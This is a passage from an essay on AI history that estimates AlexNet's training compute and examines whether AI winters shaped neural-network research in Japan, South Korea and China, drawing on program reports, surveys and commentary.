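Most of the remaining skeptics changed their minds about neural networks in 2012, when AlexNet won the annual ImageNet competition. Competing programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labeled examples. AlexNet, a deep convolutional network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, missed the correct label in its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

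We can estimate how much computing AlexNet needed. Processing one image takes about 0.72 billion multiplications, each with an addition, or 1.44 billion operations. Training takes about three times as many, because the program also has to pass errors backward and calculate the changes to the weights. The team went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times, so the total was

1.2 million × 90 × 4.32 billion ≈ 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations.

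The table shows how long this would take at various speeds, which are rounded.

| Hardware | Operations per second | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation, about 1990 | 10 million | 1,500 years |
| Desktop processor, about 2000 | 1 billion | 15 years |
| 1,000 such processors, used perfectly | 1 trillion | 5 to 6 days |
| Two graphics cards, 2012 | Nearly 1 trillion in practice | About a week |

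Training AlexNet was not feasible in 1990, but it was possible in principle by 2000. A thousand computers at an assumed price of $2,000 each would have cost $2 million, while the two graphics cards used in 2012 cost roughly $1,000 together.

In practice, a training run in 2000 would have taken longer, because processors that share a run have to keep exchanging results, and on the networks of the time they would have spent much of each day waiting. At 10% efficiency, one run would have taken almost two months. Researchers also need many trial runs to find a design that works, and few sponsors would have paid for years of them for an unfashionable method. By the mid-2000s, though, large web companies owned far more than a thousand machines and could have afforded the experiment if they had believed in it, so skepticism mattered more then than it had in 1990.

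They would also have needed the data. The ImageNet team published its collection in 2009, and the competition began in 2010. The team found the pictures on the web and paid people to check the labels through an online service that Amazon had launched in 2005. A determined company could have hired staff to do this a few years earlier, but not in 1990, when there were no web pages to search.

Some techniques were missing too. Convolutional networks and backpropagation were more than twenty years old by 2012, but AlexNet also used dropout, which Hinton's group had only just developed. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too much on any of them, which makes it less likely to memorize its examples. AlexNet's units also used a simpler response to their inputs, which made training several times faster. Neither idea needed new mathematics, and more researchers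 with faster machines would probably have found both sooner. But some of the delay came from the slow computers, because each experiment took so long.

Given these limits, a well-funded team starting in about 2005 might have matched AlexNet between 2007 and 2010, so skepticism probably delayed this result by two to five years. The estimate is rough and assumes that somebody would have paid for the labeled pictures before anyone knew how useful they would be.

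### Did hardware choose the winner?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for her argument that ideas often succeed because they suit the available machines. Neural networks are a good example. Early ones ran on special analog machines, which stored weights as continuous electrical quantities, but by about 1965 most customers preferred digital computers. These carried out one instruction at a time, which suited symbolic programs but not neural networks, which need huge numbers of similar calculations that could run simultaneously. Olazaran adds that ARPA's favored centers, which worked on symbolic AI, had most of the access to computers.

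Special hardware would not have been an easy solution. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Perceptron Controversy* thinks that building neural networks twenty years sooner would have taken an unaffordable amount of silicon. A comment is weak evidence, but Marshall Yovits of the Office of Naval Research, one of Rosenblatt's sponsors, held a similar view. He told Olazaran that a large perceptron would have been pointless in the 1960s because the technology to build it did not exist.

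Graphics cards, which were designed for video games, changed this. They perform many simple calculations at once, and in 2007 Nvidia released software that made them much easier to use for other work. Neural networks soon began to succeed in several places. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students took a few months at Microsoft to match a speech recognition system that the company had worked on for over a decade. Schmidhuber's group won a contest to recognize traffic signs in 2011, a year before AlexNet.

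The timing suggests that hardware largely determined when neural networks succeeded, but it can't explain why these groups in particular benefited, because anyone could buy the same graphics cards. Hinton's and Schmidhuber's groups had spent decades learning how to train neural networks. Without them, it might have taken several more years for anyone to try training the networks on these cards.

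## Japan and South Korea around 1990

Japan and South Korea allow a comparison between whole countries, rather than the small groups that kept working on neural networks. Japan ran the best-known AI project of the 1980s, and many observers called it a failure when it ended. South Korea had almost no AI research until the mid-1980s, but its research grew while the American AI industry collapsed. If a bust leaves harmful skepticism behind, South Korea should have gained an advantage over Japan by avoiding one.

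### What the Fifth Generation project was for

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) planned the Fifth Generation project in the late 1970s with advisers from large companies and universities. According to the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2020), the planners wanted to surpass the most advanced technology in America and Europe. They chose AI because it was the hardest part of software research and promised the greatest long-term rewards. They also chose highly parallel computers, in which many processors work on one problem at once. Western countries had made little progress with these, which left an opening for Japanese companies.

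National reputation mattered too. In a report on the project, the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro (1992) quoted his own account of its aims from ten years earlier. He had expected it to raise Japan's prestige and to refute accusations that the country only exploited knowledge from abroad.

The Fifth Generation project began in 1982 under a new body, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), and ran for eleven years, one more than planned. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. That is roughly $38 million a year, well under half the annual spending of DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative over a similar period.

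People still disagree about whether the project had a commercial purpose. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, write that industrial competitiveness was never the goal and that MITI wanted to fund basic research for the benefit of the international community. This is hard to reconcile with Wenhui Bao's account. MITI probably had both commercial and scientific aims, and the scientific aim was easier to defend after the project failed to produce commercial results.

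### How the logic machines worked

ICOT chose logic programming, the approach behind Prolog, and designed a new language, KL1, for parallel machines. A KL1 program divides a question into smaller ones that different processors can work on. For example, to decide whether a driver has committed an offense, one processor could check whether the driver was careless while another checked whether anyone was hurt. If one processor needs a result that another hasn't finished computing, it waits.

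The project built five models of a parallel computer to run such programs, with more than 1,000 processors in total. Its engineers measured speed in logical inferences, each a single step in which a program applies a rule. The table compares the original goals with the results given in the Basic Computer Technology Promotion Committee's *Final Evaluation Report* (1993).

| Original goal | Result by March 1993 |
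|---|---|
| A machine that makes 100 million inferences a second | Two models exceed 150 million at peak speed |
| Software for solving problems by inference | The KL1 language and an operating system for the machines |
| Hardware and software for storing knowledge | A parallel database that runs on the same machines |
| Interfaces that handle language, speech and images | Tools for processing Japanese text, but no finished interface |

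The fastest model had 512 processors and made 156 million inferences a second, about 100 times as many as a mainframe. These figures come from a favorable official evaluation, but outsiders confirm some of its claims. The theorem prover MGTP settled several open problems in algebra and ran more than 200 times as fast on 256 processors as on one. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, says that one of the problems took three hours on 256 processors and would have taken a month on a single processor of the same power. These times are consistent, since 256 processors working for three hours do 768 hours of work, or 32 days.

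The committee also thought KL1 made parallel programs much easier to write. ICOT's legal program, HELIC-II, searched for past cases similar to a new one and combined them with rules from the statutes. The first version of its reasoning module took nine person-months and about 4,500 lines of code. The committee estimated that the code was less than a tenth of the usual length, but that depends on a guess about how long a conventional program would have been.

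Speed alone couldn't produce general intelligence, because of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described in 1973. ICOT's machines were best suited to problems that computers could already solve, but too slowly.

The work on speech and images was less successful. ICOT wanted to treat speech and images as knowledge rather than numerical data. Its researchers found that this required a vast store of organized background knowledge, and midway through the project they concentrated on written language instead. During the same years, IBM's speech group was making progress with its statistical approach. So ICOT's project had money, talent and fast machines, but its approach to speech and images did not work.

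### How people judged it

*Merits and Faults of Fifth Generation Computer Research* (Hwang, 1992) is a review of Japan's Fifth Generation project for a South Korean science policy institute. Hwang cites a report that the project had failed to achieve a thinking machine, programming in ordinary language, pattern recognition, or a standard operating system. By her account, the team originally planned a machine with 1,000 chips and presented one with 256 processors. The committee's report, nine months later, describes the model with 512 processors, but no single machine had 1,000.

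The trade press was harsher. Tech Monitor reported that MITI had admitted failing to develop computers that reason as people do. Most of the companies had built only one-off prototypes. MITI released the software to the public, but it was of little use unless converted to run on commercial machines, which MITI planned to do in a two-year project. ICOT's problem was much like the one that ruined the makers of Lisp machines.

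Foreign scientists were kinder. Stickel conceded that ICOT had "certainly failed to solve 'the AI problem'", but added that nobody else had solved it either. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, thought the economic impact was probably close to zero but that this was the wrong way to judge basic research, which might take many more years to produce benefits. He also thought the public had mistaken a long-term vision for the project's final targets. Both men worked on automated reasoning, so they were likely to be sympathetic. The benefits Bibel expected have fallen far short of the scale he hoped for, since the field later moved to learning from data.

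Hwang thought ICOT's greatest benefit was training. Japanese computer companies sent it 184 scientists and engineers under 35. Ishikawa gives a figure of around 100, which may be the number there at any one time. They took what they had learned back to their employers, which spread knowledge of AI through Japanese industry but also separated many of the people who had worked together at ICOT.

### The turn to neural networks

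In 1992, the year the Fifth Generation program was due to end, MITI started another ten-year program, although Drew McDermott had imagined in 1984 that Japan would give up. *MITI Briefing about Real World Computing Program* (Kahaner, 1992) reported that MITI first called the new program New Information Processing Technologies and renamed it Real World Computing in October 1991. An early proposal had put the cost at $30–40 million a year, about the same as the Fifth Generation.

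The new program covered neural networks, optical computing and parallel machines as well as logic. A description of the plan published by the United Nations University gives the reason for the change of direction. Computers could already beat people at well-defined problems, where somebody could write out a procedure, but they were poor at making sense of a noisy scene or adapting to an unfamiliar situation, because nobody knew how to write the procedure. The planners called this the "algorithm crisis". They wanted computers to learn general knowledge from examples, and named Rosenblatt's perceptron as the original model for this.

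The organization of the research changed less than its content. Treleaven remarked in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that replacing every mention of logic in the Fifth Generation plan with neural networks would make it almost identical to the new plan. He meant this as praise for Japanese planning.

According to Hwang, one target was a neural computer with a million neurons. MITI was thinking on the right scale twenty years early, since AlexNet had about 650,000 neurons in 2012. The number of neurons is only a rough guide, though, because the number of connections and the amount of training data matter at least as much.

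It is less clear that disappointment caused the change. Hwang says that observers had expected poor technical results from the Fifth Generation since the late 1980s, when the project began to have difficulties. The planners' complaint about rigid computers also matches ICOT's trouble with speech and images. But neural networks had become popular again internationally in 1986, and a ministry looking for a new subject would probably have considered them anyway. Most likely, the revival supplied the idea and ICOT's difficulties made it easier to accept.

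Japan kept spending on AI and moved some of the money to the approach that would eventually work, as optimists about AI winters recommend. The results were respectable but did not give Japan the lead.

Nakamura (2002), in *Effectiveness of Japan's government sponsored research project*, found that Real World Computing compared well with the Fifth Generation in citations to its papers over the first six years. He also thought Real World Computing had probably led the companies involved to take out more patents. Citations are a weak measure here because a program in a fashionable area will attract more of them even if its work is no better.

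Computerworld's *Japan RWC project offers glimpses into IT future* describes the final exhibition of the program, then in its tenth year. The exhibits included a system that recognized a face from five stored pictures and a search engine that found songs when users hummed them. The organizers said that 19% of the research was ready for the market and predicted that 89% would be within five years. The article does not mention a neural computer with a million neurons, or any other neural network.

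The program supported research on learning, and its products included SCore, software that linked ordinary PCs so they could work together like a supercomputer. But when the program ended, the labeled photographs and graphics cards that AlexNet relied on were still years away, so Japan's turn to neural networks may have come too early to succeed within ten years.

### Did Japanese researchers avoid the name "AI"?

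After the crash in the United States, companies and researchers there often hid their AI work under other names. Something similar might have happened in Japan, but there is little evidence of it, and little of that evidence comes from researchers.

The Fifth Generation planners called their subject "knowledge information processing", and the IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's main computing society, gives a nearly identical phrase as the project's official goal. The planners chose this name by the early 1980s, when enthusiasm for AI was growing, so it can't have been a reaction to their own project's failure. The name "Real World Computing" also leaves out AI, but this is weak evidence of embarrassment because its predecessor's name had done the same.

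Other Japanese organizations used the term freely. In March 1992 a computing industry foundation published JIPDEC's *Survey of AI Technology and Market Trends*, with "artificial intelligence" in its Japanese title. The survey reported that 7.5% of establishments in industry had adopted expert systems and thought highly of them. JIPDEC worked under MITI's guidance and had reason to be positive, but it evidently didn't consider the name harmful.

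The best hint of unease among researchers is the title of a 1996 article in the computing society's magazine, *Did ICOT Conduct Research on AI?* It suggests that, three years after the project ended, people disagreed about whether its work counted as AI, perhaps because AI had become embarrassing or because much of the work was about parallel computers.

Later accounts show that people remembered the busts. In a talk published by Fujitsu (2018), a researcher who had entered AI forty years earlier described the field as swinging sharply between booms and winters. In a 2016 white paper, Japan's communications ministry placed the Fifth Generation in the second of three booms and said that computers of the time could not gather the information they needed on their own. Both accounts attribute the busts to the technology's limits. Neither describes researchers avoiding the name "AI", but both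 date from a new boom, when AI was easy to talk about.

Newspapers used the term "AI" much less before the third AI boom. Nasuno's *The Third AI Boom and the Use of AI in Companies* reports that 574 articles on the Nikkei newspaper's website used "AI" in 2015, compared with 5,662 in 2018. However, journalists may simply have had little AI news to report in 2015.

A lasting stigma is therefore possible but unproven, and it would explain only part of why the strongest AI models in 2026 come from American and Chinese companies rather than Japanese ones. Japan had not rejected neural networks in the way that American AI laboratories once did. It had some of the few researchers who continued with them in the 1970s, and its government was funding the approach from 1992.

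Weak universities are a more plausible cause. Hwang says that research at Japanese universities had fallen behind, that MITI had repeatedly said it wanted to improve it, and that the Fifth Generation had relied mainly on companies. In North America, university posts let people like Hinton work on neural networks for decades and train students who did the same. An engineer who spent a few years at ICOT and then returned to a computer company had less chance to do that. This is only a partial explanation too, because Hwang was writing in 1992, long before deep learning, and much else changed in Japan over the next twenty years.

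### South Korea's spring

South Korea started later than Japan and with far fewer resources. When Japan announced its project, South Korea had only just begun to produce computers. In 1984 a newspaper said the country was in no condition to think about such an advanced machine. South Korea's first organized community of AI researchers formed in the mid-1980s. Youjung Shin's *The Spring of Artificial Intelligence in Its Global Winter* (2019) dates the country's AI spring to 1987–1993.

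These researchers worked mainly on making computers handle Hangul, the Korean alphabet. In her earlier essay, Shin connects this work with politics. The military government that took power in 1980 promoted computers as a sign of progress and promised a "Teletopia" in which everyone would use them. But users had to know some English as well as a programming language. During the democracy movement of the late 1980s, researchers called for computers that ordinary Koreans could use. Kim Jin-Hyung, a leading AI researcher, wanted people to use speech or handwriting instead of typing.

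Reading handwritten Hangul is difficult because writers combine letters into square blocks, one per syllable. The alphabet has 14 basic consonants and 10 basic vowels. A block with one consonant and one vowel has 14 × 10 = 140 possible forms, and adding a consonant at the end gives another 140 × 14 = 1,960. That makes 2,100 blocks, and double and compound letters bring the total to more than 11,000. Many look alike. For example, the vowels ㅏ and ㅓ differ only in which side of the vertical line has the short stroke.

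In October 1989, researchers from several disciplines met at a conference on processing Hangul and the Korean language. Some had begun to think that neural networks would suit the problem better than symbolic AI. Two researchers at Pohang University wrote in 1992 that existing approaches might be "very much wrong" and that many people were looking to the human brain for a solution. Lee Yil-Byung built Sejong Net, a recognition program named after the king who invented Hangul. He modeled it on the optic nerve and had it use the timing of signals as well as their position.

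Lee found that ordinary computers could not run all the units of such networks at once, and electrical engineers started to design new hardware for the networks. In 1994 South Korea hosted the first International Conference on Neural Information Processing, where researchers from twenty countries presented 300 papers. The meeting was large for a country whose AI community was less than ten years old. It shows that Korean researchers had good international connections, but most of the papers may have come from other countries.

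### How strong is the evidence for a spring?

Shin counted books and articles from 1981 to 2000 using the keywords "brain", "neuro" and "artificial intelligence". She found the books through the search service of Naver, South Korea's largest web portal, and the articles in DBpia, a research database. The number of articles generally rose, and so did the number of books, though with some sharp drops.

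The keywords cover much more than AI. The Korean keyword for "neuro" also means "nerve", so the totals could include books on brain surgery and nervous disorders. Korean publishing and research were also growing quickly overall, and we can't tell whether AI grew faster than other subjects without comparing them. A count of publications on expert systems, neural networks and Hangul recognition would be better evidence.

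There is even less information about funding. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily during this period. Shin says in her essay that the government and industry funded the research, but neither she nor Haigh gives any amounts. Shin's descriptions of new groups, conferences and programs are more convincing than the counts and make it likely that the field grew, but they don't show how good the research was.

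*Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea*, a Korean account in AI Magazine, describes ups and downs similar to those in the rest of the world, but its summary does not date them. A decline may have come after 1994, when Shin's account ends, and that would be consistent with it. In that case, South Korea may have missed one winter and had its own later.

### Skepticism brought home

A few people brought American wariness back to South Korea. Kim earned his doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked at Hughes Research Center for four years, and returned to South Korea in 1985. He became chairman of the new Artificial Intelligence Research Association, whose vice-chairman and two of its secretaries also returned from the United States in 1985.

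Kim began warning against hype almost immediately. In the association's newsletter of May 1986, he complained that news reports exaggerated AI's successes. He wrote that he had seen many failures "that resulted from expecting too many achievements without sufficient investment", or from using immature technology on complicated problems. The association made the same point in public lectures and workshops. It held at least ten AI meetings and lectures between 1986 and 1989.

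This is the clearest evidence that missing a bust does not protect a country from skepticism. A country that starts late needs people trained abroad, who bring their memories of the bust with them.

But the skepticism was fairly mild. Lighthill had used AI's failures to question much of the field. Kim thought some projects had failed partly for lack of money, so his warning was also an argument for more investment. He chose a specific, useful problem instead of promising general intelligence. If South Korea's research did grow through this period, such caution did not prevent that growth and may have helped by keeping expectations realistic.

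The caution did not last, either. In her conference abstract, Shin says that attitudes began to change with the rise of neural networks, which Korean researchers saw as promising. Doubts about older methods seem to have made them more interested in neural networks. The newsletters also influenced work on expert systems in the 1990s, so Korean researchers had not rejected everything that had disappointed people in the United States.

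### South Korea after AlphaGo

By 1994 South Korea had a growing research community, government support and an early interest in neural networks. If missing a bust gives a country a large advantage, South Korea ought to have been among the leaders when deep learning succeeded.

In March 2016 Google's AlphaGo, a program that used neural networks, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. ICOT had written a Go-playing program more than twenty years earlier. The next year, in the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal*, the economist Park Dae-keun said that South Korea was "well behind other countries" in AI. He blamed low investment before the match and a fall, over more than ten years, in the number of engineers who could develop software.

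Park was not an AI specialist, and one quotation is a weak basis for ranking a country. However, a computing professor at KAIST, a leading South Korean science university, also told the newspaper that the country needed to strengthen its AI. South Korea was weak in AI and software even though it had just come top of international rankings for innovation and for information technology.

Korean companies such as Naver and LG have since built their own large language models, but as of 2026 South Korea has not caught up with the United States or China.

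This is strong evidence against the claim that missing a bust is enough to put a country ahead, though it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit. South Korea started almost from nothing in 1985, and it might have been further behind in 2016 if its first researchers had lost their funding in 1987. We would need to know what happened between 1994 and 2016 to judge that. Korean researchers may have given up neural networks around 2000, as most machine learning researchers elsewhere did. They read the same journals and attended the same conferences as researchers elsewhere, so a loss of interest abroad could have reached them as easily as the earlier disappointment had.

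The AlphaGo match suggests that excitement can matter more than the absence of disappointment. According to Park, the government had paid little attention to AI until AlphaGo beat a Korean champion, and then investing in AI became a popular slogan. The professor at KAIST saw a gap between the technology and the news reports about it, much as Kim had in 1986, but he was glad that the government, businesses and the media had finally begun to see why AI was important.

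## China's late start and the claim that it missed the winters

South Korea missed a bust and still fell behind. According to Goertzel, China had never had an AI winter either, and it became the main rival of the United States in AI. We need to know whether the busts really didn't affect Chinese research before we can say that missing them caused China's rise.

### Research under Mao

Chinese scientists first approached machine intelligence through cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Their leader was Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who wrote a book on the subject while under partial house arrest in the United States, where officials suspected him of communist sympathies. Wang recounts in *Five Moments in the History of Chinese Cybernetics* that Qian returned to China in 1955 and in 1962 recruited colleagues for the country's first cybernetics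 laboratory, to serve national defense.

China also had Soviet help, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences used to build the country's first electronic computer in 1958. When the Soviet Union recalled its experts in 1960, they took most of their documents and equipment with them. Cao, Zhao and colleagues report in *AI in China* that the academy then cancelled 21 planned projects but kept all those on computing and semiconductors.

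The Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign of 1966–1976 against supposed enemies of socialism, did far more damage. Using China's largest database of research papers, Cao and colleagues found that the number of scientific publications was lowest in 1967, recovered slightly in 1972 and 1973, and began to increase in all fields in 1977. The counts are rough because the database omits many documents from the period, and they exclude work that produced no papers. By Wang's account, China had about 20 times as many electronics factories in 1970 as in 1965, and textile workers in small local factories were soon building computers. This work gave China some practical skills, but it was not research on what computers could do.

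The engineer Jiang Xinsong lived through both the interruption and the recovery. ChinaTalk's *China's Robotics Dream Began in 1972* describes how he and two colleagues at an automation institute in Shenyang read everything they could find on AI, then petitioned the government to invest in it. Leaders of the academy were sympathetic, but when the three men returned to Beijing in early 1973 to interest particular industries, many people thought robots belonged in science fiction.

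A new political campaign then made the subject dangerous. Radical scholars called AI and robotics "idealist pseudoscience". In Marxist philosophy, idealism is the mistake of treating mind as more basic than matter, and talk of manufactured minds seemed to encourage it. One magazine rejected AI on the grounds that if artificial things could create intelligence, something more intelligent than people was bound to appear. It also objected that Soviet academicians were promoting the subject.

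In Britain at about the same time, Lighthill complained in his report that AI had achieved too little. The Chinese radicals, however, did not base their attack on any failed project, so nobody had to overturn a technical finding when the politics changed. In 1978, two years after Mao's death, more than 1,000 scientists drafted a national plan in which they expected machines to take over some mental work.

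In *Artificial Intelligence Research in the People's Republic of China*, Xinsong, Guoning and Yu (1983) told American readers that AI research had been very active in China since the 1970s. The first author was evidently Jiang, listed by his given name instead of his surname. His description fits the years after 1976 much better than the years before, when radicals were attacking him for this research.

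### How AI became respectable

In 1978 a national science conference gave a major award to Wu Wenjun, who had found a way for computers to prove geometry theorems. His method translates a theorem into equations between coordinates, then uses algebra to check whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

A simple example is the theorem that the diagonals of a parallelogram cut each other in half, which a computer can prove without a drawing. Let the corners be (0, 0), (*a*, 0), (*a* + *b*, *c*) and (*b*, *c*). The diagonal from (0, 0) to (*a* + *b*, *c*) has its midpoint at ((*a* + *b*)/2, *c*/2). The other diagonal, from (*a*, 0) to (*b*, *c*), has the same midpoint, so the theorem is true for every parallelogram.

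*The Development History of AI in China*, a textbook chapter, dates the start of the discipline there to September 1981, when researchers founded the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence in Changsha. At the founding conference, Yu Guangyuan led a large discussion of how people should think about AI and urged them to support it as a new science, which suggests that not everyone already did.

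Doubts continued for several years. In 1986 Tsinghua University's council discussed a proposed book on AI three times before letting the university's press publish it. The chapter does not explain the hesitation, which may have been about the manuscript and not the subject. Jiang faced the more practical objection that a country with so much cheap labor had little use for automation. He answered that China needed to gain experience by making cheap robots, and that dangerous jobs such as mining would eventually be short of workers. Qian's support for AI may have hurt the field as well as helped it, because in the 1980s he also promoted research on paranormal abilities.

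Generous state funding arrived in 1986. That March, four scientists bypassed official channels and had the son-in-law of China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, bring Deng a letter asking for more research money. Deng approved the request in two days. The resulting 863 Program had more than 10 billion yuan to spend over 15 years, which ChinaTalk puts at about $8 billion in 2026 dollars. Scientists rather than politicians decided how to spend it, and Jiang became one of the program's chief scientists.

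AI was a fairly small part of the program, which covered seven fields, including biotechnology, space and energy. An equal split would have given each field about $76 million a year in today's money, and AI was only a part of two of them, information technology and automation. By comparison, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $100 million a year in the 1980s, or well over $200 million in today's money. Chinese salaries were much lower, however, so the same amount paid for more work.

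### Did the winters pass China by?

China counts as a community untouched by the AI winters because it had little AI research to lose in 1973, and the research it had in 1987 kept growing. China's 863 Program was just getting started when the American market for Lisp machines collapsed that year.

But Chinese researchers followed the same fashions as researchers elsewhere. Cao and colleagues searched for papers published up to 1990 and found 2,161 on AI, 1,689 on expert systems and 319 on fifth-generation computers. A Chinese defense commission held a national seminar on fifth-generation computers in 1985. So Chinese researchers had put work into ideas that were about to disappoint people in other countries, even though China had no crash of its own.

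Foreign opinion also had some influence. According to ChinaTalk, the 863 Program put robotics in a separate area from computing, in line with an international trend as the AI winter approached. From 1980, China also sent many students to Western countries, and some came back to lead AI research. They had the same chance to learn caution abroad as the founders of South Korea's AI community.

### The argument for a Chinese advantage

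Goertzel's argument deserves attention because it was a prediction, made three years before AlexNet. If he was right about attitudes, Chinese officials should have funded ambitious projects before American officials did, especially in AGI, which American sponsors had the most reason to distrust. Goertzel's friend Hugo de Garis, who ran an "artificial brain" laboratory at Xiamen University, was just as hopeful about China.

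Goertzel himself became one of the foreign experts on whom his prediction depended, and spent years in China according to CSET's *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*. (CSET is a research center on security and technology at Georgetown University.)

A more recent version of the argument leaves out the winters. *Why China's AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise*, a 2025 World Economic Forum opinion article by a former employee of the Chinese search company Baidu, calls faith in technology one of China's most important advantages. It compares Chinese attitudes to the hopeful television series *Star Trek* and Western ones to the gloomy *Black Mirror*. But it also credits technical education, government planning, computing infrastructure and open release of models, and doesn't try to separate the effect of optimism from the effects of these other factors.

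Attitudes to AGI are a more direct test, since Goertzel thought Chinese students were less skeptical about it than Americans. CSET's summary of *China’s Cognitive AI Research* finds that a broad group of credible Chinese scholars takes AGI seriously and has a mandate to achieve it first. But The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues that China's strategy puts long-term development first, while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* likewise describes official Chinese statements as more cautious than the intense American debate.

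These accounts are compatible, because scholars can be ambitious while their government is careful. They fit less well with Goertzel's expectation. Even if memories of failure made Americans wary of AGI in 2009, American companies were openly racing toward it by 2025.

### Kai-Fu Lee's different argument

The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, also thinks that recent developments in AI favor the country, but for reasons unrelated to the AI winters. *History of AI Development in China and its Entrepreneurial and Innovative Capabilities*, a personal essay, summarizes his case. In the "age of discovery", progress depended on a few elite researchers, mostly in the West. Once deep learning worked, an "age of implementation" began, when progress depended more on engineers and entrepreneurs who could turn known methods into products.

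China was well prepared for this change. Its internet companies had copied one another for years, and the survivors had learned to improve products quickly and keep costs down. They also had many users. More users produce more data, which improves the product and attracts still more users. Some also gained access to government data. SenseTime, for example, supplied face recognition to the authorities and received images from public cameras.

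Lee's argument requires only that someone else makes the discoveries and publishes them, so it would hold even if Chinese engineers had lived through the AI winters. It is also mainly about how fast companies use AI, rather than the pace of research. A country could lead in the use of face recognition without speeding up the next breakthrough.

The advantage would shrink if discoveries became decisive again. In a discussion quoted by ChinaTalk, Li Hang expected Chinese companies to do well at applying AI, as they had with the mobile internet. Zhang Hongjiang replied that this time might be different, because the goal is now a general system. He said that each time OpenAI adds a feature, some companies that had built a product around the same task go bankrupt.

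Huang Ping, who studies innovation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, sides more with Lee. In an article translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, he writes that China is weak at going from "0 to 1" but strong at "1 to 10". He attributes this to a culture that values practical learning over knowledge for its own sake. He thinks the government should create demand for AI instead of spending heavily on basic research.

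The cultural explanation is doubtful. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* notes that Chinese researchers make up a significant share of leading AI teams in the United States, but major international awards rarely, if ever, go to breakthroughs made at Chinese institutions. If the same people do more original work after they move, the institutions probably matter more than the culture they grew up in. The most original people may also be the ones who leave.

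### What officials and the public thought

By 2018 China's leaders knew about the AI winters. That year Tan Tieniu, a computer vision specialist and senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the national legislature. In *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018), he blames several of the field's downturns on unrealistic goals. His example is early programs that could not prove that the sum of two continuous functions is continuous.

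Tan drew encouraging lessons from this history, telling the legislators to set realistic goals and tolerate failure. He praised Hinton for persisting with neural networks for 30 years and said that without the "cold winters" there would be no new spring. Tan could use these failures to argue for patience because his audience knew that AI had recovered, which the officials who read Lighthill in 1973 could not have known.

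Both AI hype and warnings against it were circulating in China before AlphaGo. In 2015 a translated blog post about superintelligent machines spread widely on the messaging service WeChat. Wang Weilian, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, responded with a Chinese-language column asking whether "singularity theory", the idea that machines will soon surpass people and transform society, was science or junk. He complained that the post mixed scientific speculation with charts that had no real data behind them.

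Surveys do find a large difference in mood. openDemocracy's *Understanding China’s pragmatic AI optimism* cites a Stanford University study in which 84% of Chinese respondents said they were excited about AI, compared with 38% of Americans. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticize a national priority.

The essay attributes much of the enthusiasm to fear of falling behind. China was slow to industrialize in the nineteenth century and suffered for it at the hands of foreign powers, and many people still remember being poor. Chinese schoolchildren learn the saying that backwardness invites beatings. Someone who fears falling behind may embrace AI without expecting to enjoy the results.

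The survey is even weaker evidence about the effects of the AI winters. The winters made people doubt that AI would work. Americans who dislike AI in 2026 more often fear that it will work and take their jobs or their control over their lives, and few of them can be reacting to the failure of expert systems.

### When China adopted deep learning

If China benefited from missing the skepticism, the benefit should have appeared before 2012, when Chinese researchers could have been among the few who persisted with neural networks. But none of the four most important groups was in China.

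*The Development History of AI in China* lists representative state-funded projects from the early 2000s, including search engines, iris recognition, robot navigation and expert systems for farming. The chapter also describes expert systems that monitored blast furnaces. The list is selective, and these systems may have been useful, but it suggests that Chinese sponsors kept supporting expert systems long after interest in them had faded at the main American research conference. We would expect this if a bust helps move effort away from an old approach and China had no bust.

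Poverty is another explanation. According to the essay on Lee, before the internet became easily available in the mid-2000s, students learned about foreign AI mainly from outdated, badly translated textbooks and the occasional visiting lecturer. A student in China could have picked up the skepticism about neural networks from an old Western textbook without hearing about the disappointments that caused it.

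After AlexNet's victory in 2012, China followed the United States quickly but did not get ahead:

- About 2013: Interest in AI surges at Baidu, which sets up an institute for deep learning during these years.
- March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol.
- May 2016: Two Chinese government bodies publish a three-year plan for AI.
- October 2016: The US government publishes a plan for AI research.
- July 2017: China's State Council issues a national AI plan with goals for 2030.

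Lee himself wrote that most of China's technology community "didn't properly wake up to the deep-learning revolution" until 2016. Huang describes China as catching up from 2012 to 2019, using American chips and software such as Google's TensorFlow. The Chinese government acted at about the same time as the American one. The main stimulus seems to have been the public victory of a foreign program, as it was in South Korea.

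China was publishing many AI papers before its research became influential. Tan told the legislators that China published more AI papers than any other country but ranked 34th in average citations, adjusted for differences between fields. Many ordinary papers can pull down such an average, so the ranking doesn't rule out some excellent work. But it does make it unlikely that a lack of skepticism had given China a hidden lead in research.

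### China's own disappointment

Tan also warned that Chinese AI risked forming a bubble. He said that after AlphaGo's victory, local governments, companies and investors had "swarmed like bees" into the industry, and that some organizations had relabeled their work as AI for improper gain.

By the end of the following year, investors were talking about a Chinese AI winter. DigiChina's *Could an ‘AI Winter’ Be on the Horizon for China?* (2019) describes the complaints of an anonymous investor known as DougLong. Customers had plenty of data, but much of it was useless. In one project to detect faulty tires, workers had to climb piles of dusty tires and write down model numbers and faults, and on hot days some made up the entries. Conditions in real use also differed from those in the test data used to train the systems. Specialists disliked long projects at customers' sites because they had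 no time to publish.

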